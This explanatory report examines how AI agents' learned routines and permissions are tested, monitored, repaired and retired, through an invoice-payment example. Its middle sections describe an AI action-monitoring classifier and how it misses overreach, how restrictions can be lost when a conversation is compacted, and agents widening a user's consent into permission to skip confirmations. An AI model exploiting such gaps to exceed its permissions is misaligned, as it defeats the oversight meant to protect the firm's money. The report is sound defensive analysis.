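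Ding and colleagues suggest quarantining each new record so that it can't affect what the agent does until the system has checked that its source is trustworthy and the permission behind it is still valid. After that, the permission could become narrower but never silently wider. In their example, an agent could turn a shopper's preference for fast checkout into permission to skip the confirmation over the course of many purchases.

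### Replaying old cases

One way to test a quarantined routine is to run it on past cases. *AUTO* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) does this with programs compiled from an agent's behaviour. It records the agent's inputs and answers, compiles a program from them, and runs the program on every distinct recorded input. The developer must choose the pass mark before compiling. If AUTO can't measure a result, the test is inconclusive, which blocks release as a failure would.

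The researchers tried this on small sets of inputs they had designed themselves. A request-routing program matched the agent in 36 of 40 cases, exactly the required 90%, and passed. A program for summarising support tickets matched in 17 of 40, far below the required 80%, so AUTO rejected it. In a run with only 20 tickets, a summariser passed with 85%.

Even the 90% may overstate how well the program handles new cases. AUTO withheld a quarter of the routing cases from the compiler. In another run, the compiler had access to all 40 cases and the program matched the agent on every one, so the four errors probably came from the ten withheld cases. If so, the program matched the agent on only six of ten new cases.

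A replay test also needs cases with different answers. A language model once proposed a program that gave the same output for every input, and AUTO rejected it because a recorded case contradicted it. The bookkeeper approved all twenty invoices, so a program that pays every invoice would match her record.

Her approvals also fit both a program that pays the account printed on the invoice and one that always pays Harlow's usual account, because the two accounts were the same in all twenty cases. Replay compares the routine's decision c(s) with her decision q(s) only for the situations s in the record, so the two decisions can differ in any other situation without affecting the score.

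The firm could fill part of this gap with made-up invoices. The twenty real ones shared ten features, any of which might matter to the bookkeeper. The firm could copy an approved invoice ten times, change a different feature in each copy, and ask her whether she would pay each one. If each of her conditions depends on just one feature, her ten answers identify them all. The firm can then test a program on the copies she refuses, which it must not pay.

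Replay also treats mistakes in the original answers as correct. In a longer test with 300 support tickets, AUTO's programs agreed with the agent on 96.9% of previously recorded inputs. But 53.8% of the programs' answers were wrong according to the test's labels, because the tickets belonged to six categories and the agent used only three. If the bookkeeper had once approved a fraudulent invoice by mistake, a program that refused it would score worse on a replay test.

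### Learning only from verified successes

Another safeguard is to be more selective about which runs a routine can learn from. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe their employer's commercial service, Zep Agent Skills, which writes skills from records of agents' work.

A tool, an authorised person or an outside system has to confirm that an action succeeded, because the service doesn't accept the agent's own report. The service weighs each confirmation by the identity of whoever submits it. A failed attempt and its successful retry count as one piece of evidence.

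One language model then proposes a skill, citing recorded events for each claim in it. Ordinary code matches the citations to stored events, and a second model judges whether the events support the claims. Failed runs can support a warning, but not a step in the procedure. A skill based on a single successful run can apply only to the tools and environments in that run.

These citations let a reviewer trace each condition back to its source, which supplies some of what a Hermes skill lacks. But they can only justify conditions that are already in the skill. If the model left out "the account is the same as before", the reviewer would have no such claim to check.

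Zep doesn't run a new skill before releasing it, because that would require a sandbox and every customer's tools and passwords. By default, new skills that pass Zep's automatic checks go live without human approval. Customers can run their own tests and make release depend on the results. They can also require a person to approve any skill that uses certain tools, which would be sensible for payments.

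After release, the service gives each skill a trust value based on its verified uses. This is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for its success rate (a Wilson interval). For a skill that has succeeded in all n uses, it works out as

n / (n + 3.84)

One success gives a trust value of 21%, twenty give 84%, and a hundred give 96%. The values are suitably low for short records. But as with utility in ACT-R, more successes raise the value without adding any condition missing from the routine.

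The value also depends on what counts as success. If the firm accepts the bank's confirmation as proof that a payment succeeded, a payment to a fraudster also counts as a verified success. Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that the service authenticates the source of a confirmation but doesn't check whether the confirmation is true.

In one test, Claude Opus 5.5 attempted tasks from three benchmarks, and its successes were compiled into skills. Three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills. The skills raised the success rate by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points in all 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark. On the banking benchmark, the average gain was 17.0 points on tasks where Opus had succeeded in all four attempts and 0.6 points on tasks where it had failed every time.

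This is good evidence that skills help cheaper models repeat tasks that a stronger model has already solved. It provides little evidence about new tasks, although a smaller experiment with household chores in unfamiliar simulated rooms also found gains. The experiments compared using a skill with using none, so they don't show how much the verification contributed.

In one case, the compiler merged two procedures with opposite rules, one for items that were "liked and downloaded" and one for items that were "liked or downloaded". The merged skill kept only one rule, and two of the model combinations did worse on these tasks with skills than without them.

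### Checking each step and each action

A routine that passes its tests can still go wrong in use, because a language model doesn't follow a skill the same way every time. *SKILLSENTRY* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that compares each action an agent plans with the steps of its skill. If the agent departs from the procedure, the program prompts it to plan again. The program accepts the final result only after the agent has completed every required step. Across 15 skills, this raised the success rate by 24.1% on average and reduced the variation between repeated runs by 41.1%. The method would make an invoice assistant much less likely to skip an account check that was in its skill, but it wouldn't add the check if the skill had left it out.

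Claude Code's auto mode checks actions whether or not they are part of a skill. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the order of these checks. Saved rules mostly come first, though auto mode ignores very broad approval rules. A rule that requires a prompt still triggers one. Claude Code then allows reading and most edits to files in the working folder. A classifier reviews nearly everything else, and there are some actions it never approves.

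The version that Anthropic described in March 2026 works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully, but only about actions that the first has flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also let more harmful actions through. In the test with 52 real cases of overreach, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

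Auto mode interprets a user's consent narrowly. If it blocks a force-push and the user replies "you can force-push", the block remains because the user hasn't named the branch that the agent would overwrite. A more specific approval normally covers one action, unless the user says it is standing. Restrictions such as "don't push" stay in force until the user lifts them, but auto mode's classifier rereads them from the conversation each time, so compacting the conversation can remove them, as apparently happened in the case of Yue's inbox. Anthropic recommends a saved rule for anything that must never happen.

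If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would have to attempt about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty blocks. So reaching the limit usually means the agent keeps trying something it shouldn't, or the classifier lacks information about the firm's systems.

This fallback needs a person to take over, and often nobody is there when a routine runs unattended. In March, Anthropic wrote that such a run would end when it reached the limit on blocked actions. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. Either way, the limit counts only blocked actions, so a bad payment that the classifier allows doesn't trigger a human review.

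### Four ways to bring the person back

The bookkeeper could review the routine's conditions before it starts. People reject a much larger share of plans than of permission prompts, which suggests they think harder about a written plan. Claude Code also lets users edit a plan before approving it, so she could add "only to account 4471", but she would have to think of this scope statement herself. A form with a field for "when not to use this" might help, because an empty field is easier to notice than a missing sentence. Zep's skills have such a field, along with others for preconditions and reasons to stop.

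She could also check a random one in ten finished payments. At two minutes per check, this averages 12 seconds per payment, not much more than the eight seconds that people in Yan's simulated day spent on each action. Sampling works best for faults that repeat. If a compiled program pays £480 whatever the invoice amount, sampling has a 65% chance of finding the fault within ten payments and an 88% chance within twenty. It has a 10% chance of finding a single fraudulent payment, and only after the money has gone.

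A third option is to ask only when a case differs from earlier ones. Claude Code's auto mode does this in a small way. The first time the agent uses its file-reading or search tools outside the working folders, it asks the person whether to allow this from now on, allow it once, refuse it once or block it permanently.

Deciding which inputs count as different is difficult. AUTO compares the text of each new input with its recorded inputs and sends unfamiliar ones back to the original agent. In the 300-ticket test, the researchers introduced new kinds of ticket three times. With a loose setting, the compiled program answered 272 tickets itself and got 133 (48.9%) wrong, with no sign of an error. In 32 cases, it labelled a security problem as an ordinary bug. With a stricter setting, it got 55 (28.4%) wrong of the 194 it answered.

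Comparing text would probably work badly for invoices. A forged invoice that copies Harlow's layout and changes only the account number is almost identical to the real ones, while a harmless redesign looks unfamiliar. Comparing particular features would be better. If the bookkeeper hasn't judged any made-up invoices, the assistant could ask her whenever one of the ten constant features changes. This is the most cautious rule her record supports, because it treats all ten as conditions. It would cause some needless questions at first, but assuming she reads them, the assistant could stop checking a feature once she approved an invoice in which only that feature had changed.

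Finally, the permission could expire, as permissions on phones and in browsers already do. Google (2021) describes a feature in Android 11 that resets an app's permissions if nobody uses the app for a few months. The Register (2021) reported that Google kept "a few months" vague so that nobody could game the limit. It also pointed out that some apps work mainly in the background, and that a child-safety app shouldn't suddenly lose access to location data.

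Letting unused permissions expire removes forgotten ones, but a routine that pays an invoice every month keeps using its permission. Chrome's rule for notifications is closer to what an agent needs. Agarwal's *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* explains that the browser withdraws a site's permission to send notifications if the site sends many and the user hardly ever responds. Chrome tells the user, who can restore the permission. In Google's tests, total notification clicks barely changed, so people don't seem to have missed much.

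An agent could apply the same idea to its reports. If a routine ran often but the bookkeeper had stopped opening the summaries, its permission would lapse until she renewed it. But neither Google's tests nor the Android feature shows whether people think carefully when they renew a permission.

Many organisations also have managers regularly review who still needs access to what, and these reviews could cover agents' routines. Managers might start approving out of habit here too, especially if they have to confirm fifty permissions in one sitting.

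### Which checks would catch the new account number?

Suppose that an invoice in Harlow's name arrives with a fraudster's account number, and that the bookkeeper recognises half of the bad payments she looks at. These are rough estimates of how often each check would help:

| Check | Chance of catching the payment |
|---|---|
| Replaying the twenty approved invoices | 0% |
| Learning only from payments that the bank confirmed | 0% |
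| Letting the permission expire after months of disuse | 0% |
| Reviewing one finished payment in ten | 5%, after the money has left |
| Asking for renewed permission at every tenth payment | 5% |
| Asking whenever the account number changes | 50% |
| Blocking any account that isn't on file | 100%, unless someone has put the fraudster's account on file |

Asking the user when an account number changes works ten times better than asking at every tenth payment, because the question always comes when there is a change to catch. It may work better still if the prompt shows the old and new numbers side by side, so the user doesn't have to spot the change.

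Auto mode is hard to place in the table. If the firm had saved the rule `pay_invoice --supplier Harlow *`, the payment would probably never reach the classifier, because auto mode ignores only rules that let an agent run almost anything. Without the saved rule, the classifier would receive the new account number in the command. But Anthropic removes the results of the agent's tool calls, such as the text of the invoice or the supplier's record, from the requests that Claude Code itself sends, so that hostile text in them can't influence the decision. The classifier would then have nothing to compare the number with unless the usual account appeared in the bookkeeper's messages, the project's instruction file or an earlier payment in the same session.

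Blocking payments to unknown accounts is the most reliable check here and one of the simplest, since a few lines of code in the payment program can do it without a language model. The risk then moves to the list of accounts on file, because an assistant that could update the list from an invoice would defeat the block. Changing an account should therefore require a person, ideally one who phones the supplier on a number the firm already had. These checks will slightly delay Harlow's payment if it really has changed banks.

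## How are outdated or mistaken routines found, repaired and retired?

If Harlow really does change banks, the check that protects the firm from fraud will start to block genuine payments. One of the routine's assumptions is no longer true, even though the routine passed all its tests and nobody has edited it. A change in tools, data or surroundings that makes a stored procedure's assumptions false is called *drift*. Other routines are wrong from the day the agent saves them, but nobody notices until an unusual case comes up.

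Some drift is easy to notice. If the bank moves its payment page, the assistant gets an error message. Drift is harder to notice when the command still runs. If a new version of the payment program reads amounts in pence instead of pounds, the command that used to pay £480 will pay £4.80, and the program will report success.

### Deciding which assumptions to check

One way to find drift is to check every web address, version number and setting that a skill mentions, and raise an alarm if any has changed. This causes many false alarms, because a lot of these details don't matter. For example, an outdated version number may stop the skill from working if it is in an installation command, but it is harmless in a comment.

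Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, built SkillGuard, a program that first works out which details matter:

1. Ordinary code searches the skill for 15 kinds of detail, such as web addresses, version numbers and the names of settings.
2. A language model adds assumptions that are hard to find this way, such as the expected format of a reply. It labels each assumption "operational" if the skill relies on it and "incidental" if not.
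3. SkillGuard ignores the incidental ones. It compares the rest with a list of known changes, or with live sources such as public registries of software packages.
4. If an operational assumption no longer holds, SkillGuard reports it along with the passage it came from.

Each assumption is a record c = (t, r, v, e) of its type, role, value and evidence. In the invoice skill, t might be "web address", r "operational", v the address of the bank's payment page, and e the sentence that tells the assistant to open that page. A typical skill produces 15 to 40 of these records.

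To test SkillGuard, the researchers assembled 281 cases of real or realistic drift and 599 cases in which nothing relevant had changed. SkillGuard raised no false alarms in the 599, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Probes that checked every value, without first deciding whether it mattered, had a false-positive rate of 40%.

More than half of the 599 cases were fairly easy, since 49 involved no change and 300 changed only the skill's formatting. The other 250 are better evidence because a value had changed that the skill didn't depend on, and SkillGuard still raised no false alarms.

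SkillGuard missed a lot of real drift, though. It found 32 of 42 known changes (76%) with the best of five language models and 24% with the weakest. This was also the easier kind of test, because SkillGuard received the old and new values and only had to work out whether the skill relied on the old one.

In a harder test, SkillGuard had no list of changes and scanned 49 real skills, 22 of which had drifted. It flagged 14 skills, 12 of them correctly. A later review decided that the other two had also drifted, but Fan and colleagues kept the original count. This caution seems right, because one of the two cases was a documentation page that had moved, which their paper gives as an example of a change that may be harmless.

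An alarm from SkillGuard is therefore worth investigating, but the lack of one is little reassurance, because 10 of the 35 skills it didn't flag had drifted.

### Changes that no probe can find

SkillGuard was better at finding the kinds of drift that tend to cause an obvious error anyway. With the best model, it found all eight changes to web addresses and version numbers, but only nine of 14 changes to settings or data formats. The switch from pounds to pence is of the second kind. These numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense, because a program can easily test whether an address still works but not whether a number still means the same thing.

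Running the whole skill in a test environment should catch more. Fan and colleagues treat this as the ideal, but it requires a working copy of everything the skill uses. For the invoice routine, this would include a bank that accepts pretend payments.

SkillGuard also can't test a condition that the skill leaves out. If the bookkeeper checks the stockroom for the goods but the skill doesn't include that check, the firm could move its deliveries to another building and SkillGuard wouldn't flag the change.

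A change in what the owner wants is even harder to detect. Suppose the firm runs short of cash and the bookkeeper decides to pay every supplier at the end of the month, or she has a dispute with Harlow and wants to hold back payment until they settle it. The payment page still works, the account number is right and the goods have arrived, but she would no longer approve the payment. In the earlier notation, her decision q(s) has changed while the situation s has stayed the same. No test of the surroundings can detect this, so she has to tell the assistant or the assistant has to ask her.

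### Updating an outdated skill

When SkillGuard finds a failed assumption, it asks a language model to repair the skill. Fan and colleagues compared this with other ways of describing the problem to the model:

| What the model had to work with | Rounds of repair | Skills repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Only the information that the skill was out of date | 1 | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| A plain description of the change | 1 | 12 of 20 (60%) |
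| The failed assumption from SkillGuard | 1 | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| Its own feedback on earlier attempts | 3 | 16 of 20 (80%) |

Most of the rise from 10% to 78% probably comes from telling the model what had changed. A plain description of the change was enough to reach 60%, and the difference between that and SkillGuard's result could be due to chance.

The test for success was also fairly weak. A repair passed if the new value appeared in the skill and the old one was gone, whether or not the skill then worked. SkillGuard writes two versions and keeps the first that passes this test, which may have raised its score. The 78% covers only the drift it had found. Of all 42 known changes, it found and repaired 25 (60%).

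SkillGuard repaired none of the three cases in which a service had changed how users log in. Those repairs need a new sequence of steps, and SkillGuard is best at replacing one value with another. Fan and colleagues advise people to review repairs before using them, especially repairs to logins and data formats.

Even a simple replacement can be dangerous in a payment routine. If the assistant takes a new account number on an invoice as a sign that its skill is out of date and updates the skill to match, the repair defeats the account check.

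### How Soar overrides a wrong rule

Soar's learning mechanism, chunking, adds new rules but never changes existing ones. Laird (1988), in *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar*, therefore proposed correcting the agent's decisions instead of its stored knowledge. The wrong rule stays in memory, and the agent learns a new rule that outweighs the old one where it would cause a mistake.

In *Learning in Tele-autonomous Systems using Soar*, Laird, Yager and colleagues used this method with a robot arm that lines up small blocks. The robot had learned to pick up a cube by moving its gripper above the cube, then lowering and closing the gripper. The researchers then gave it a triangular prism. From above, the prism looks like a cube with a line down the middle, but the gripper can hold it only by its two vertical faces. If the gripper closes at any other angle, it rises and leaves the block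 on the table.

The robot recovers in several steps:

1. After moving its arm out of the camera's view, the robot detects that the block is still on the table. At least one of its decisions must have been wrong.
2. It stops trusting its own rules. To do this, it adds a dummy action along with preferences that make the action both better and worse than all the others. The contradiction causes an impasse, so the robot has to reconsider every decision.
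3. When it reconsiders lowering the gripper, a person directs it to compare the gripper's angle with the line on the block, and then marks the action as a failure.
4. Chunking turns this into a new rule. If the gripper is above a block and its angle differs from the line, the robot should prefer rotating the gripper to lowering it.
5. The person confirms that rotating leads to success, and the robot's older rules do the rest.

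From then on, the robot turned its gripper to the right angle before picking up a prism.

The person had to point out the feature that mattered. If they had only said that lowering the gripper was bad, the robot would have learned to avoid it with every block, including cubes. A refusal without a reason is therefore as hard to learn from as the bookkeeper's approvals. If she rejects an invoice with a new account number without saying why, the assistant might conclude that she no longer wants to pay Harlow.

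The advantage of this method is that the agent only needs to find the decision that went wrong, not which of its many rules caused it. But the old rule still applies wherever the new one doesn't, so a block of some third shape could cause the same failure again.

The method probably works less well for language models. Soar has a fixed procedure for weighing conflicting preferences, so its designers can ensure that a correction takes precedence. If a language model loads one skill with an instruction to pay Harlow and another with an instruction to check the account first, it might follow either. Editing or deleting the old skill seems safer than adding a correction elsewhere.

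### Looking for the cause of a mistake

*Knowledge-directed Adaptation in Multi-level Agents* (Laird, Pearson and Huffman, 1996) describes an agent that could look for the cause of a mistake by itself. It combined Instructo-Soar, which learns from spoken-style instructions, with a recovery system named IMPROV.

In one example, a table holds a light, a red button and a green button. The instructor says, "To turn on the light, push the red button." The agent generalizes too broadly and learns that any button on the table turns on the light. When it later pushes the green button, the light stays off and the agent has no rule for what to do next. IMPROV treats the missing rule as a sign of error.

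IMPROV then tries other plans until one works, in this case pushing the red button. It compares the successful plan with the failed one to find out why only one worked. But the buttons differ in position as well as colour, so the agent may have to guess which difference matters. A wrong guess can lead to another error and another recovery.

A person can help at any stage, for example by saying "Stop!" just before a mistake, or "Think about color" when the agent is looking for the cause. The researchers gave the agent only enough knowledge for simple examples like this one, so their work shows the method is possible but not how well it would do on larger tasks.

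Earlier versions of Instructo-Soar asked the instructor to confirm guesses like "any button will do". The researchers dropped this step because the agent could correct its mistakes afterwards. That is reasonable when pressing the wrong button does no harm and the light plainly stays off. For the invoice routine, asking first would be better than learning from mistakes, because a wrong payment costs money and the first sign of trouble may be a reminder from Harlow weeks later.

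### Forgetting rules that nobody uses

An agent could also retire old routines by deleting rules. Researchers working on Soar tried deleting rules mainly to make agents faster.

Kennedy and De Jong (2003), in *Characteristics of Long-term Learning in Soar*, first measured how often agents used the rules they had learned:

| Task | Rules learned | Used at least once | Used more than ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
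| Physics problems | 1,373 | 55% | 2% |
| Learning categories | 500 | 46% | 13% |
| Controlling a simulated tank | 4,437 | 58% | 25% |

They then had the tank agent delete any learned rule it had not used for 5,000 decision cycles. They based this kind of limit on plots of how many later uses of its rules an agent would miss at each possible limit. Over ten runs, the agent spent significantly less total time choosing actions than it did when it kept every rule.

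In 1988, Markovitch and Scott found that their learning system did best after they had removed about 90% of its learned rules, as Kennedy and Trafton report in *Long-Term Symbolic Learning in Soar and ACT-R*. ACT-R, by contrast, keeps all its rules. A rule that has done badly rarely fires, but later experience can bring it back into use.

Deleting a learned rule in Soar is usually safe because the agent still has the knowledge it started with. Kennedy and De Jong removed only learned rules, so the tank agent could still work out what to do, though it might take longer. Derbinsky and Laird later developed a policy of forgetting rules that an agent could relearn. *Extending Semantic and Episodic Memory*, a set of Soar project slides, describes the aim as "competence preserving" forgetting and says the same algorithms manage learned rules and working memory.

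This works well for rules that are correct but rarely useful. It helps much less with wrong rules, because an agent that can relearn a rule can also relearn its mistake. If a Soar agent's reasoning doesn't include checking account numbers, then after its payment rule is deleted, it will derive the same rule again on the next invoice. IMPROV avoids this by first correcting the agent's beliefs about how the world works. The agent then plans again and learns a new rule from the corrected reasoning.

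If an assistant deletes something it learned from people, it can't always work it out again from general knowledge. Suppose the bookkeeper once explained that Harlow often sends incomplete deliveries and that someone should count the boxes. If the assistant deletes this instruction because no delivery has been short for a year, it could learn it again only from her, perhaps after a payment for goods that never came.

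### Revising procedures after a failure

Language-model agents can edit their procedures directly, because most of these are ordinary text. Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Memp*, studied how an agent should do this. Their system, MemP, turns records of past tasks into procedures and updates them as the agent works. They describe an update as

M(t+1) = U(M(t), E(t), τ_t)

Here M(t) is the current store of procedures, τ_t is the set of tasks completed so far, and E(t) is feedback on how they went. The function U can add or revise procedures and delete obsolete ones.

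Fang and colleagues compared three policies on a series of tasks:

- **Add everything.** The agent turns every run into a procedure, including failed ones.
- **Add only successes.** The agent discards failed runs.
- **Revise after failure.** If a stored procedure leads to a failure, the agent combines it with the record of what went wrong and rewrites it.

Performance improved over time with all three policies, but revision worked best. By the last group of tasks, it was 0.7 points ahead of the next best policy and had saved 14 more steps.

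MemP describes its system as one that also "deprecates" old procedures, but none of the three policies tests this separately. Discarding a failed run keeps it out of the store, and revising a procedure replaces it with a new version. Neither shows what happens when an agent has to decide to remove a procedure it once relied on. Some evidence suggests that removal would be useful, because retrieving too many procedures at once lowered performance, partly by including less accurate ones.

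The benchmark also reported whether each task had succeeded, feedback that few real assistants get. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that MemP can't yet determine this on its own, so it wouldn't revise the invoice procedure after paying a fraudster unless someone reported the mistake.

A later study, *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026), raises doubts about whether such revisions help with new tasks. It used MemP and several other systems to revise skills for working with PDF files, spreadsheets and presentations. When MemP learned from a narrow range of experience, scores rose by 13.9 points on the tasks used for learning but by only 2.5 on new ones. With more varied experience, the gains were 7.3 and 0.0 points. With the same varied experience, the update method from Hermes gained 3.7 points on the learning tasks and 18.0 on new ones, so the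 problem isn't common to all systems.

A revision that helps one person may harm another. Belikova and colleagues tested a skill for PDF files that had been revised on one profession's tasks. The revision raised that profession's results by 6.2 to 11.7 points but lowered another's by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly wanted summaries from the files, while data scientists wanted the data. If two departments share an invoice skill, a repair for one should also pass the other's tests.

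Their test program keeps every version of a skill, links each run to the version that produced it, and can restore an earlier one. This makes it much easier to undo a bad repair, but restoring an old version also brings back whatever was wrong with it.

### A busy routine can lose money

Time since last use is a poor guide to whether a routine does harm, because a harmful routine may run every day and a vital one only once a year. The time a routine saves, which Minton's utility formula measures, is also a poor guide.

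Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A firm's assistant makes 100 payments a month without asking. Each saves $2 of staff time, but one payment in 200 is wrong, and a wrong payment costs $1,000. On average, each month brings:

- savings of 100 × $2 = $200
- losses of 100 × 1/200 × $1,000 = $500
- a net loss of $300

More generally, if a routine runs N times a month, saves s each time, and makes a mistake costing L in a share p of cases, its monthly value is

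N(s − pL)

The frequency N only multiplies the result. If the part in brackets is negative, running the routine more often makes it worse.

Yet this routine would score well on most of the measures described so far. It is in constant use, so a policy of removing unused routines would never remove it. It succeeds 99.5% of the time. After 200 payments with one known mistake, the trust value Zep's service assigns to skills would be about 97%. If mistakes are independent, 61% of months pass without one, and in those months the firm sees only the $200 it has saved.

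The firm would also have trouble measuring p. If someone checks one in ten finished payments and recognises every mistake among them, they would find a mistake about every 20 months on average. By then, the routine would have lost around $6,000. To break even, the routine can make at most one mistake in 500 payments. Showing with 95% confidence that it meets this limit takes about 1,500 checked payments with no mistakes, or 15 months of checking everything.

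Reducing L is often easier. If a limit on the size of payments brought the average cost of a mistake down to $300, the losses would fall to $150 a month and the routine would gain $50. Larger payments would go back to the bookkeeper.

A rule that removes anything unused for six months would remove a yearly routine, such as renewing the firm's fire insurance, before its second run. If only the permission expires, as in the examples from phones and browsers, the assistant asks the bookkeeper before renewing. If the rule also deletes the schedule, nobody gets a reminder, and the firm may not discover that its insurance has lapsed until after a fire. It therefore seems reasonable to let unused permissions expire automatically but have a person decide whether to delete unused procedures and schedules.

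### Knight Capital's old trading code

Leaving a retired routine in place can be very expensive. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after old trading code started running again. This didn't involve AI, and programmers had written the routine by hand. But the incomplete retirement is unusually well documented because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated it and described what happened in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

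Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. If anything had triggered Power Peg after that, it would have kept sending orders even after filling the customer's order.

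In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a different purpose. It reused an order marker that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades involving 397 million shares.

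Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight then made the problem worse while trying to fix it. Its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Power Peg was still on those servers, so the marked orders now triggered it there too. The fault was in the earlier version, so restoring that version spread the problem, though rolling back is often a sensible response to a faulty update.

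Knight also lacked a reliable way to stop the losses. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but reaching it didn't stop new orders. A person had to notice the problem on a monitoring screen, which didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

According to the SEC, a simple second check of the installation could have prevented all this. It also criticised Knight for responding to earlier incidents mostly with changes that would prevent the same problem from happening again. Soar's overriding rules have a similar weakness, since each one covers only the kind of mistake that led to it. In a settlement, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013) without admitting or denying the findings.

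### What to remove

To retire a routine completely, a firm has to remove four things:

| What to remove | What remained at Knight | What might remain in the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure | The Power Peg code, unused since 2003 | The skill file, and any programs compiled from it |
| Its triggers | The marker on orders, which the new code reused | A schedule, a call from another program, or another skill that uses this one |
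| Its permissions | Access to the stock exchanges, with no automatic limit on the firm's total exposure | Saved rules such as `pay_invoice --supplier Harlow *`, and the connection to the bank |
| Its copies | The old code on the server that the technician missed | Skills and rules on other computers, in backups or in colleagues' settings |

Deleting the skill file alone may not stop the payments. If the saved rule remains, the assistant can work out the steps again and pay Harlow without a prompt. Removing the permission first is safer because any attempt to pay then triggers a prompt, even if the firm has overlooked a schedule or a copy of the skill.

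Permissions can be hard to remove when several routines share them. Knight's new code needed the same access to the exchanges as Power Peg, so Knight couldn't simply cut off that access. Similarly, a rule such as `pay_invoice *` might cover both Harlow and the electricity company, so the firm would have to replace it with a rule that covers only the electricity company. The firm should also look for broader rules that still allow payments to Harlow, such as `python *` if the assistant pays through a Python script.

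The firm can then test the result by switching off the bank connection, giving the assistant an ordinary invoice from Harlow, and checking that it asks before trying to pay. The firm should repeat the test after restoring a backup or an earlier version of the software, since either could bring back the old skill or rule.

The assistant may also still have the log of twenty approvals. If it learns from past work, it could use them to write the same skill again or suggest the same permission to the bookkeeper. The firm can delete the log, but may need it for its accounts. If the firm keeps the log, the assistant needs a note of what the firm retired and why, stored where the assistant will read it before writing another skill.
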